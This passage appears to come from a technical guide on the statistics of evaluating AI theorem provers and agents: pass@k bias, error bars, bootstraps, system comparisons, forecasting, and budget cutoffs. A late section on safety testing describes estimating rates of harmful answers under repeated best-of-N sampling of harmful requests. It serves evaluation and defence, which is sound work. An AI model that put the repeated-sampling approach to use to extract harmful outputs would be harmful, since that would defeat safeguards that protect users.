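Teams often save money by retrying only the problems they have not yet solved. This is a fair way to find out how many problems a system solves within a given number of attempts, as long as the cost includes the failures. But putting the resulting counts into the subset formula gives biased estimates. Suppose every problem in a set has a 50% chance of success per attempt. One attempt at each solves half of them, and each solved problem is recorded as one success in one attempt, or 100%. If the other half get eight more attempts each, they average four successes in nine attempts,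 or 44%. The average over the set is 72%, well above the true pass@1 of 50%.

Stopping at the first success causes the same kind of error on a single problem. If p is 20% and attempts continue until one succeeds, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts averages 40%. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents the error in both cases. When that is too expensive, the first attempt at each problem still gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1.

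A problem's statement can also change between attempts. PutnamBench corrected its Lean version of one problem before h1 solved it in seven of eight attempts, so the failure in the original run should not be pooled with those eight.

An attempt with a $1,000 budget has more chances to succeed than one with $300, so a pass@k estimate that pools attempts with unequal caps doesn't describe any particular budget. In Adamczewski and Bloom's experiment, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 1 in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. The formula gives a pass@2 of 83% for these results. Within a $300 cap, no attempt succeeded, so the estimate is 0%.

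When the caps differ, it is safest to cut every attempt off at the lowest one and count only the successes within it. This discards later successes, but nobody knows whether the attempts with smaller budgets would have succeeded had they continued. Even two carefully measured pools may not be comparable. For example, a pass@10 for AlphaProof Nexus refers to attempts lasting up to 48 hours, while a pass@10 for h1 may refer to attempts costing up to $150.

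## Putting error bars on a solve rate when runs are expensive

If a system solves 7 problems out of 10, its true solve rate could be well above or below 70%. Error bars show how far off the observed rate could plausibly be. They usually show a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. With only a few expensive attempts, the interval is wide and the standard formula for it often fails.

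### Which problems the interval covers

The "true rate" can mean the share of the tested problems that the system would solve on average over many reruns, or the share it would solve of all problems of the same kind, most of them untested. The only uncertainty about the first comes from luck in individual attempts, while the second also depends on luck in which problems were chosen for the test.

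A published interval should make clear whether it applies only to the problems tested or also to new ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives important open problems, such as P versus NP, as a case where only the particular problems matter. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider skill, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed treating their questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) labels its main interval as one for a fixed set of problems and adds others that allow for new ones.

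Suppose a system makes m attempts at each of n problems and solves problem i with probability p_i per attempt. The variance of its average solve rate, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(p_i)/n + (average of p_i(1 − p_i))/(nm).

Here Var(p_i) measures how much the problems differ in difficulty, and p_i(1 − p_i) is the variance of a single attempt at problem i. For a fixed set of problems, Var(p_i)/n drops out because a rerun would use the same problems, so more attempts can shrink the error as far as the budget allows. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* stresses that Var(p_i)/n remains for a wider population of problems, however many attempts each problem gets.

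Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Claude Opus 4.6 four times on FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. It solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 of them, an average of 29%. The spread of the four runs suggests a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the solve rate on these 23 theorems. The standard error for theorems of this kind in general is much larger, about 9 points. More runs would reduce the first error but barely change the second.

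A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* reports a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The standard error was 7.3 points for the wider population of tasks and 2.0 points for those 20 tasks alone. Treating the 400 results as 400 tasks gave 2.5 points, which is too low for the population and too high for the 20 tasks. The correct standard error for the population is the standard deviation of the n problems' average solve rates, divided by √n.

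### Spending 100 attempts

Suppose someone can pay for 100 attempts and wants to know the average pass@1. Miller works with a simple case in which p_i is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Var(p_i) is then 1/12, and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 1/6. The formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Problems × attempts at each | For these problems only | For all problems of the kind |
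|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 50 × 2 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 4.1 | 10.0 |

The error for the tested problems depends only on the total number of attempts, so it is the same in every row. The error for the wider population doubles when the same number of attempts is spread over ten problems instead of a hundred. So trying a new problem is usually worth more than another attempt at an old one, provided it costs no more.

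There are still good reasons to repeat attempts on the same problem. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that m attempts per problem generally determine pass@k only up to k = m, however many problems there are, so one attempt per problem generally can't determine pass@10. It also can't show how much results vary on the same problem. And for a fixed list of open conjectures, there may be no new problems to add.

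New problems also have to differ from the old ones in more than their details. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics questions made by changing the details in a set of templates. Across repeated draws of 100 questions, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each question came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten questions each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

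The standard correction for questions that share a source multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between their results. Qiu measured a ρ of about 0.74 for questions from the same template, so 100 questions from ten templates give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Results on tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, with a typical ρ of about 0.03. Related problems also appear in formal mathematics, where two of the six Erdős problems on which Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus, 12(i) and 12(ii), are parts of the same question.

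### Intervals for small counts

The textbook interval for s successes in n attempts relies on the normal approximation. It takes the observed rate p̂ = s/n and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The usual normal-approximation interval is unreliable with few attempts. When the solve rate is near 0% or 100%, the number of solves has a skewed distribution, which a symmetric interval cannot match. The limits can also fall below 0% or above 100%. The worst problem is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so ten failures in ten attempts give an interval of zero width, as if the solve rate were known to be exactly 0%.

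Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated results whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, and three of these are in common use.

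The **Clopper-Pearson**, or exact, interval contains the values of p that are compatible with the count. For 7 successes in 10, the lower limit is 35%, because at that p, 7 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 93%, where 7 or fewer would be equally rare.

The **Wilson** interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate p instead of from the observed rate. It contains every p for which

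|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

A **Bayesian** interval starts from a belief about the solve rate p. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after s successes and f failures the belief becomes a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, and p has a 95% chance of lying inside it, given the starting belief.

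| Result | Normal approximation | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 35% to 93% | 40% to 89% | 39% to 89% |
| 1 of 8 | −10% to 35% | 0.3% to 53% | 2% to 47% | 3% to 48% |
| 0 of 16 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 21% | 0% to 19% | 0.1% to 20% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than it needs to be. But Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true solve rate is, which seems worth the extra width for a safety evaluator who must put an upper limit on a dangerous ability. The Bayesian interval depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is generous for open conjectures because it gives an untried problem an average solve chance of 50%.

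All three intervals work for repeated attempts at one problem, or for one attempt at each of several problems when estimating the solve rate across the wider population of problems. They don't work for repeated attempts at several problems, because 70 successes from ten attempts at each of ten problems are not equivalent to 70 successes in 100 independent attempts. With one attempt at each problem in a fixed set, the intervals tend to be too wide.

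### Sixteen failures on Erdős problem 125

h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro made sixteen attempts at Erdős problem 125, and all of them failed. The one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. (The table's 21% is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% on each side.) So the record is compatible with a system that solves the problem once in every six or seven tries.

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus proved the same problem in half of its attempts, while the basic version, built much like h1, succeeded in only one in ten groups of ten attempts. That suggests a p of around 1% for the basic version. A system with a 1% chance per attempt would fail sixteen times in a row 85% of the time, whereas one with a 50% chance would do so about one time in 65,000.

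All sixteen attempts ended in Lean timeouts from which the harness could not recover, so the mathematics alone did not cause the failures. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of h1's interface to Lean. The 17% upper bound therefore applies only to h1 with that interface. It is the right figure for deciding whether to pay for a seventeenth attempt with the same software, but it does not limit how often the model could succeed with a better interface, because no attempt tested one.

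A shared technical fault can also undermine the calculation. If one bad configuration file had caused all sixteen failures, they would be a single piece of evidence about the file. An evaluator with a long run of failures should therefore read the logs before calculating a limit.

### Intervals for pass@k

For a single problem, pass@k rises with p, so the limits for p convert directly into limits for pass@k. The agent from the previous section solved a problem in 7 of 100 attempts, which gives an exact interval for p of 2.9% to 13.9%. Using 1 − (1 − p)^k, the interval for pass@10 is 25% to 78%, around an estimate of 53%. Even after 100 attempts, which would cost $10,000 at $100 each, it is unclear whether ten attempts would solve the problem more often than not.

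If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, the subset estimate of pass@10 is zero, but the upper confidence limit is 85%. That limit corresponds to a solve rate of 17% per attempt, at which ten more attempts would probably include a success.

There is also an exact formula for the variance of the subset estimate. With a pool of m attempts and q = 1 − p, it is

Σ_{r=1}^{k} [C(k, r) × C(m − k, k − r) / C(m, k)] × (q^(2k − r) − q^(2k))

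The part in square brackets is the chance that two random subsets of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common, and the more they share, the more their results agree. When k = 1, the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/m. Because p is unknown, the observed rate has to be used instead, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* warns that this gives a problem with no successes an estimated error of zero. The average over a set of hard problems can therefore look very precise when most of them were never solved, even though the unsolved problems are the ones we know least about.

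All the points on a pass@k curve are calculated from the same attempts, so they move up or down together. If the agent had happened to succeed 4 times instead of 7, the estimate of pass@3 would have been 12% instead of 20%, and pass@10 would have been 35% instead of 53%. With 11 successes, they would have been 30% and 71%. Ten points that line up neatly are therefore no stronger evidence than one, and an interval for the gain from three attempts to ten has to be calculated for the difference itself.

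### What to resample in a bootstrap

When there is no convenient formula for a quantity's error bars, analysts usually use a bootstrap. They first decide what kind of item to draw, which is the important choice. They then draw items at random from the old data set to make a new one, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate the quantity. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

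- Drawing whole problems, each with all its attempts, gives an interval for the wider population.
- Drawing attempts separately within each problem, while keeping every problem, gives an interval for the fixed set.
- Drawing problems and then attempts within them looks thorough but counts the luck of the attempts twice, because the observed results on each problem already contain it. With ten problems and ten attempts at each, in Miller's simple case, the interval comes out about 7% too wide.

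Moalla and colleagues used two of these approaches. To compare sets of tools on 100 problems, they resampled whole problems, using the same draw for every set of tools. To compare prompts on the six Erdős problems, they resampled whole runs, keeping each run's results on all six problems together. Every resample contained the same six problems, so the resulting interval does not cover other open problems.

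When problems share sources, the intervals should come from resampling the sources, but this works poorly when there are only a few. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling templates contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates. Intervals from resampling software projects contained it 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, since every draw then returns the same project. Widening the ordinary interval using a ρ from earlier results worked much better for pass@1, where the intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time. For pass@16 on the mathematics questions, the widened intervals contained it only 76% of the time with ten templates.

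A bootstrap only resamples the observed outcomes, so if all sixteen attempts fail, every resample contains sixteen failures and the interval has zero width, as it does with the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals also contain the true value too rarely on small samples in general. For pass@k, drawing attempts with replacement also brings back the bias of the plug-in estimate.

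### Comparing two systems

When two systems attempt the same problems, it is best to compare them problem by problem. Both tend to do well on the easy problems and badly on the hard ones, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference. The variance of the difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

so the more the systems agree about which problems are hard, the smaller it gets.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives an example with 104 booking tasks. A model solved 53.4% before further training and 62.7% after it, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.8 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would just include zero. When the scores are paired by task, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval runs from about 7 to 11 points.

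After pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from the attempts. In one comparison of two models during training, Wang found that the error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the error from single attempts. Averaging 36 attempts per problem would have cut the total error to about a quarter of its size. The rule that new problems reduce error more than extra attempts therefore matters less in paired comparisons of similar systems. Extra attempts at the same problems reduce error almost as much, and they can help a lot if the benchmark cannot grow.

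Comparisons based on single runs are unreliable even on benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

By Miller's formula, you need about 3,630 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two systems. This assumes one attempt per problem, uniformly distributed difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' chances of success. At $100 per attempt, testing both systems would cost around $727,000.

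When two systems each attempt every problem once, only the problems that exactly one of them solved help show which is better. If the systems were equally good, each of these problems would be equally likely to favor either one. Six such problems would all favor one system or the other 3% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. A lead of fewer than six problems therefore does not reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the trailing system solved nothing that the leader missed.

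On FormalQualBench with Claude Opus 4.7, h1 solved 8 theorems in four hours and MerLean, a system that breaks theorems into smaller results, solved 9. That difference of one theorem is well within the variation between h1's own runs with Opus 4.6. One run is enough to show that h1 beat AxProverBase with Gemini 3 Flash, because h1 solved every problem AxProverBase solved and 51 more.

The group theory theorem that set MerLean apart from h1 is limited evidence that MerLean is the better system. MerLean has one reported proof of it, while h1 failed on it eleven times with Opus 4.7. If both systems had the same chance per attempt and one of the twelve attempts succeeded, the success would be MerLean's 8% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the theorem was singled out only after the two systems had got different results on it.

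Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference. When h1 retried the last two PutnamBench problems, it solved one in 7 of 8 attempts and the other in 1 of 8. The exact intervals, 47% to 99.7% and 0.3% to 53%, overlap. Yet if the problems were equally hard, a split at least this uneven would happen only 1% of the time.

### Error bars on cost per solve

Cost per solve is harder to estimate precisely than a solve rate because it is divided by the number of solves. A change of one or two solves hardly affects the result when there are 600, but can roughly double or halve it when there are three.

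In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 conjectures for about $20,000, or $10,000 per solve. If we treat the 68 as a sample of similar conjectures, the exact interval for the solve rate is 0.4% to 10.2%. Spending per attempt hardly varied because nearly every attempt used its full budget. Dividing that spending by the two limits of the interval gives a cost per solve between about $2,900 and $82,000.

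A bootstrap would do worse here. About 13% of the resampled sets would contain neither solved conjecture, and their cost per solve would be infinite, so the upper end of a 95% interval would be infinite too. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. It estimates the share of a training gain that a cheaper method recovers. The gain is the denominator and also varies, so an estimate of 92% has an interval of 76% to 121%. One way to avoid infinite values is to report solves per $1,000 spent, which is zero when there are no solves.

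Runs with no solves still give a lower limit on the average cost of a solve. h1's eleven failures on the group theory theorem cost $6,000, or about $545 each. The one-sided 95% upper limit on p after eleven failures is 24%, so a proof with that set-up would cost at least about $2,300 on average.

Mean spend per problem is easier to put error bars on because its denominator, the number of problems, is fixed. Moalla and colleagues compared two versions of h1, in which the model that writes progress notes received either a full transcript or a short summary. The two versions cost $9.00 and $9.17 per problem. The paired interval for the change runs from −6.9% to +11.5%, so the experiment does not show which is cheaper. A few very expensive problems can still make such an interval unreliable. In the full PutnamBench run, two problems account for about half of the $17.86 average, and one in seven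 resampled sets would contain neither and average around $9.

### When a single run is enough

Moalla and colleagues ran most of their configurations only once. Repeating everything would have multiplied an already large bill, and they argue that repeats were unnecessary for most of their claims. These are existence claims that a simple harness *can* reach a certain score at a certain cost, and one run is enough to establish them because a validator checked every proof.

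One successful attempt is enough to settle an individual theorem. h1 settled eight targets listed as open in Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems stated in Lean, and those proofs would remain valid even if the next hundred attempts failed. One run can also give a good estimate of the solve rate on a large benchmark. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, and random variation between attempts contributes a standard error of at most about 1.4 problems.

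However, a proof does not show how often the system would find it again. After one success in one attempt, the one-sided 95% lower limit on p is 5%, and that limit is too high if the problem was singled out because the system solved it. The eight open targets that h1 settled came from a pool of 236. If every target had had the same 3.4% chance, h1 would still have settled eight on average, but a second run would have settled mostly different ones.

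The defence also applies only to successes. One failed run does not show that a system cannot solve a problem, so a claim that one harness can solve a problem another cannot requires repeated attempts with the harness that failed. Moalla and colleagues made eleven failed attempts at the group theory theorem and sixteen at Erdős problem 125, but the upper limits on the solve rates are still 24% and 17%.

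Estimating solve rates and ranking systems also take more than one run, and picking the best of several overstates performance. On FormalQualBench, h1's best run with Opus 4.6 solved 8 theorems, as many as OpenGauss, a system that prescribes a planning and review routine, but h1's average was 6.75. Moalla and colleagues list all four results and say that they draw no conclusion from the best one alone.

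The same limits apply to costs. h1 proved the hardest problem of the 2025 Putnam competition for $81.52, but one result doesn't establish the average cost of such a proof.

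## Predicting results for more attempts than were run

Suppose someone makes 20 attempts at each of 100 problems and wants to know how many would be solved with 1,000 attempts each. Finding out directly would take 100,000 attempts instead of 2,000, so a good forecast could save 98% of the attempts. But the forecast depends mostly on the problems that haven't been solved yet, and 20 failures give little information about those.

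### Why the simple methods fail

The subset estimator needs at least k attempts per problem, so with 20 attempts per problem it can estimate only up to pass@20. The plug-in formula works for any k, but it assigns zero solve probability to a problem with no successes. If 41 of the 100 problems have no successes, the predicted solve rate cannot exceed 59%.

Another common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues point out several faults in this. The points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts. They also differ in precision, but ordinary regression gives them equal weight. With 20 attempts at a problem where p = 5%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for pass@1 and 48 for pass@20.

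A line can also fit the observed range but have the wrong slope beyond it. Suppose the share of problems unsolved after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2. The first term is larger for the first 13 attempts. A straight line on logarithmic scales through the values at 1 and 20 attempts predicts that 0.5% of problems will be unsolved after 1,000. The actual share is 2.6%, nearly all from the second term.

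### Fitting the spread of difficulty

A better approach is to model how p varies across problems and work out the curve from that.

1. For each problem, count the attempts, n, and the successes, s.
2. Assume that p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution. The chance of s successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen problem is then C(n, s) × B(a + s, b + n − s) / B(a, b), where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). This is called the beta-binomial distribution.
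3. Multiply these chances together over all the problems to get the likelihood, and search by computer for the a and b that make it largest.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) works out the integral, which gives pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b).

The last formula also works when k is larger than the number of attempts made. A problem with no successes now counts as evidence that p is small, but doesn't force p to zero. Under Beta(0.5, 4.5), for example, 42% of problems would have no success in 20 attempts, but 1,000 attempts at each problem would solve 93% of the whole set.

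*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* uses a scaled Beta distribution, which has an upper limit below 1, because on some problem sets even the easiest problem has a p of only 1% or 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues sort the observed success rates into bins and fit the distribution to the number of problems in each bin. On simulated data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit, or matched that fit's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. They did not test forecasts of pass@k itself.

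Kazdan and colleagues found that the binning puts too many problems near p = 0, which makes the forecasts too low. They instead fit the beta-binomial distribution directly to the counts. Adding an upper limit below 1 did not improve their predictions.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, programming contests and harmful requests for which earlier teams had recorded 10,000 attempts each. They fitted it to small samples of those attempts and forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000. It matched or beat the straight line and the binned fit across the models and budgets they tried. For some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower, so its typical error was about a third as large.

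The comparison with the straight line is somewhat unfair. The paper's line relates the logarithm of pass@k to the logarithm of k, so its forecasts could exceed 100%, and often did. The power law that Brown and colleagues fitted uses the negative logarithm of pass@k and cannot exceed 100%.

In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues used 256 attempts on 64 problems to forecast pass@1,000. The typical error was 0.4 points for the beta-binomial fit and 17 points for the binned one. However, the simulated values of p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the beta-binomial fit already assumed the right shape.

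Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a separate test from AI safety in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They used 100 tries at each of 159 harmful requests to forecast what share would get a harmful answer at least once in 1,000 tries. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, their forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 at most. The plug-in formula was off by 12.04 points on average.

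Their preferred version takes only the exponent a from the fit and starts from the measured result at n attempts:

share unsolved after k ≈ (share unsolved after n) × (n/k)^a.

With 42% unsolved after 20 attempts and a = 0.5, this gives 5.9% unsolved after 1,000 attempts, close to the 6.5% from the full formula. Starting from a measured point makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in b. However, Feng and colleagues extrapolated only tenfold in their main test, and going from 20 attempts to 1,000 is a fiftyfold extrapolation.

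### Two distributions that fit the same results

A model can fit the observed counts well and still forecast poorly. Here are made-up results for 20 attempts at each of 100 problems, with two possible explanations. Under explanation A, p follows Beta(0.5, 4.5). Under explanation B, 20% of the problems are impossible and p follows Beta(1, 7) for the rest. The average p is 10% in both.

| Successes in 20 attempts | Problems observed | Expected under A | Expected under B |
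|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
| 1 | 17 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.3 | 12.1 |
| 3 to 5 | 19 | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

These counts are almost exactly as likely under A as under B. The forecasts agree at first and then separate:

| Attempts per problem | Solved under A | Solved under B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 59% |
| 100 | 80% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 79% |
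| No limit | 100% | 80% |

After 1,000 attempts, about 7 problems remain unsolved under A and 21 under B. The two differ only in the left tail of the distribution, where p is close to zero. A problem with p = 0.2% has a 96% chance of no success in 20 attempts, so it looks like an impossible one. In 1,000 attempts, it has an 86% chance of at least one success.

The most useful extra data would therefore come from the 41 problems with no successes. Another 180 attempts at each would solve about 27 of them if A is right and 18 if B is right. Twenty attempts at each of 100 new problems would hardly help, because A and B would again predict nearly the same counts.

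With enough new problems, the small differences in the first table would show which explanation was right. But other pairs of explanations could not be told apart with 20 attempts per problem, however many problems were tested. Singh and Singh describe a way to find the most extreme distributions that give exactly the same probability for each number of successes in 20 attempts. For Beta(0.5, 4.5), their method gives a distribution in which 14.8% of the problems are impossible and pass@1,000 is 85% instead of 93%.

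They also applied it to the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues recorded. They asked what one could learn about pass@1,000 from 16 or 64 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited number of similar problems. The table shows the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

| Problems and model | From all 10,000 attempts | Range possible from 16 | Range possible from 64 | Beta forecast from 64 |
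|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 8.7% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 4.3% |
| School mathematics, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| Programming contests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% | 72.3% |

(Singh and Singh fitted the Beta forecasts to slightly smoothed success rates. On the same basis, the programming figure in the second column would be about 68%, and the others would barely change.)

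Going from 16 attempts to 64 removed most of the ambiguity in all four cases, but the ranges don't include ordinary sampling error, so results from a real evaluation with 100 to 150 problems would be much less certain. The Beta forecast was wrong even where the counts left almost no ambiguity. It was worst on school mathematics, where one problem had a p of 0.13% and every other problem was above 20%, because a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no weight to a single very hard one.

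### Dynamic sampling

Kazdan and colleagues use a dynamic rule that gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far or, if several are tied, to one of those with the fewest attempts. For example, with 200 attempts for ten problems with p = 0.5 and ten with p = 0.01, an equal split gives each problem ten attempts. Under the dynamic rule, each easy problem stops receiving attempts after its first success, which takes two attempts on average. That leaves about 180 attempts for the hard problems, or 18 each.

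If each problem's solve rate p were known, the best allocation for a simple plug-in forecast would give each problem attempts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)). For a forecast of k = 1,000 attempts, this value is largest at p = 1 in 2,000 and practically zero at p = 1%. Because p isn't known beforehand, the dynamic rule serves as a rough substitute.

Choosing attempts this way would bias the subset estimator, for the same reason that retrying only the failures does. It does not distort the likelihood, because a given sequence of s successes and n − s failures has probability p^s(1 − p)^(n − s) regardless of why the attempts stopped.

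The benefit of dynamic sampling depends on the mix of problems. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 problems, half with p = 0.3 and half impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. When attempts were split equally among the problems, the fit did not distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones, and its forecasts were too high and improved slowly. Dynamic sampling corrected the forecasts with far fewer attempts. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the benefit of dynamic sampling from that of the better fit. When most problems are hard, few drop out early, so dynamic sampling ends up splitting attempts almost equally and would do little for a list of open conjectures.

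### When not to trust a forecast

A Beta forecast assumes that no problem is impossible. Kazdan and colleagues also tried adding a group of impossible problems to the model, but the two explanations above show why the size of that group is hard to estimate. If every attempt fails, the best fit sets p = 0 for every problem and the forecast is zero for every k. This would have happened with the Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested on programming contests.

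The fitted distribution also applies only to the set-up that produced the data, so a new model needs new data. Singh and Singh note that changing the prompt, the token limit or the scoring changes p. For example, a forecast from $300 attempts could have missed the three Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved only at higher cost. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) tries to forecast across token limits by modelling both when a run finishes and whether its answer is right, but it needed training data from 1,400 questions at six limits.

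The method is too expensive for many hard problems. At $100 per attempt, the 2,000 attempts in the example would cost $200,000. Most of the Erdős conjectures received between two and five attempts, and a forecast of pass@1,000 from so few would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. Even a good forecast gives only the share of a set that a system would solve, not whether it would solve a particular conjecture.

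### Rare failures in safety testing

In safety testing, the "success" is often a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with deployed models that may process billions of queries a day. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses would find no harmful answers 99% of the time, but a million uses a day would produce one a day on average. After 10,000 clean results, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.03%, which would mean up to 300 harmful answers a day at that volume.

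Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one response per request at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it did so at least once for 74%. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples but less safe after about 1,000 responses per request. Another model judged which answers were harmful. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

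Angell and colleagues also found a way to match ordinary sampling's estimates of rare answers with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the copy, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the copy. A harmful response that is 100 times as likely from the copy counts as a hundredth of a response. The method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, but it requires access to the model's internals and token probabilities, which outside evaluators often lack.

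The methods so far repeat the same requests, but deployed models also receive new ones, a few of which may be far more dangerous than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely the worst of these are to produce a specific harmful output. They calculate the probability p of that output for each test prompt, mostly from the model's token probabilities, which lets them measure values far too small to show up in samples. They then take the ten highest values, plot −ln(−ln p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

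They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the new prompts from the same source, but real attackers adapt their prompts to what works. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* partly addresses this problem by simulating how people will use a model instead of relying on handcrafted prompts. OpenAI still considers traditional tests crucial for the rarest failures.

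## Dividing a budget between more attempts, longer attempts and other problems

Someone with $1,000 and an unsolved problem could spend all the money on one long attempt, split it into ten attempts of $100, or try the problem once and spend the rest on other problems. The best choice depends on how the chance of success grows as an attempt continues, and on whether the person needs this particular answer.

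### The best cutoff for one problem

Let F(t) be the chance that an attempt has solved the problem by the time it has cost t dollars. Suppose someone stops every attempt at a cutoff of t and starts a new one, until one succeeds. That takes 1/F(t) attempts on average. Each costs m(t) on average, which is less than t when some attempts succeed early. The expected cost of a solution is therefore

m(t) / F(t),

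and the best cutoff is the t that makes this smallest. The rule comes from Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. They studied randomized algorithms whose answers are always correct but whose running times vary, and showed that for someone who knows F, restarting at the best fixed cutoff is optimal.

On each of these two made-up problems, an attempt has a 60% chance of succeeding by the time it has cost $200, and it can succeed only at the three costs shown.

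| Cutoff | A: chance of success | A: cost per solve | B: chance of success | B: cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30% | $33 | 1% | $1,000 |
| $50 | 40% | $95 | 10% | $496 |
| $200 | 60% | $213 | 60% | $308 |

For example, with a $50 cutoff on problem A, 30% of attempts cost $10 and the other 70% cost $50. That averages $38, and $38 / 0.4 = $95.

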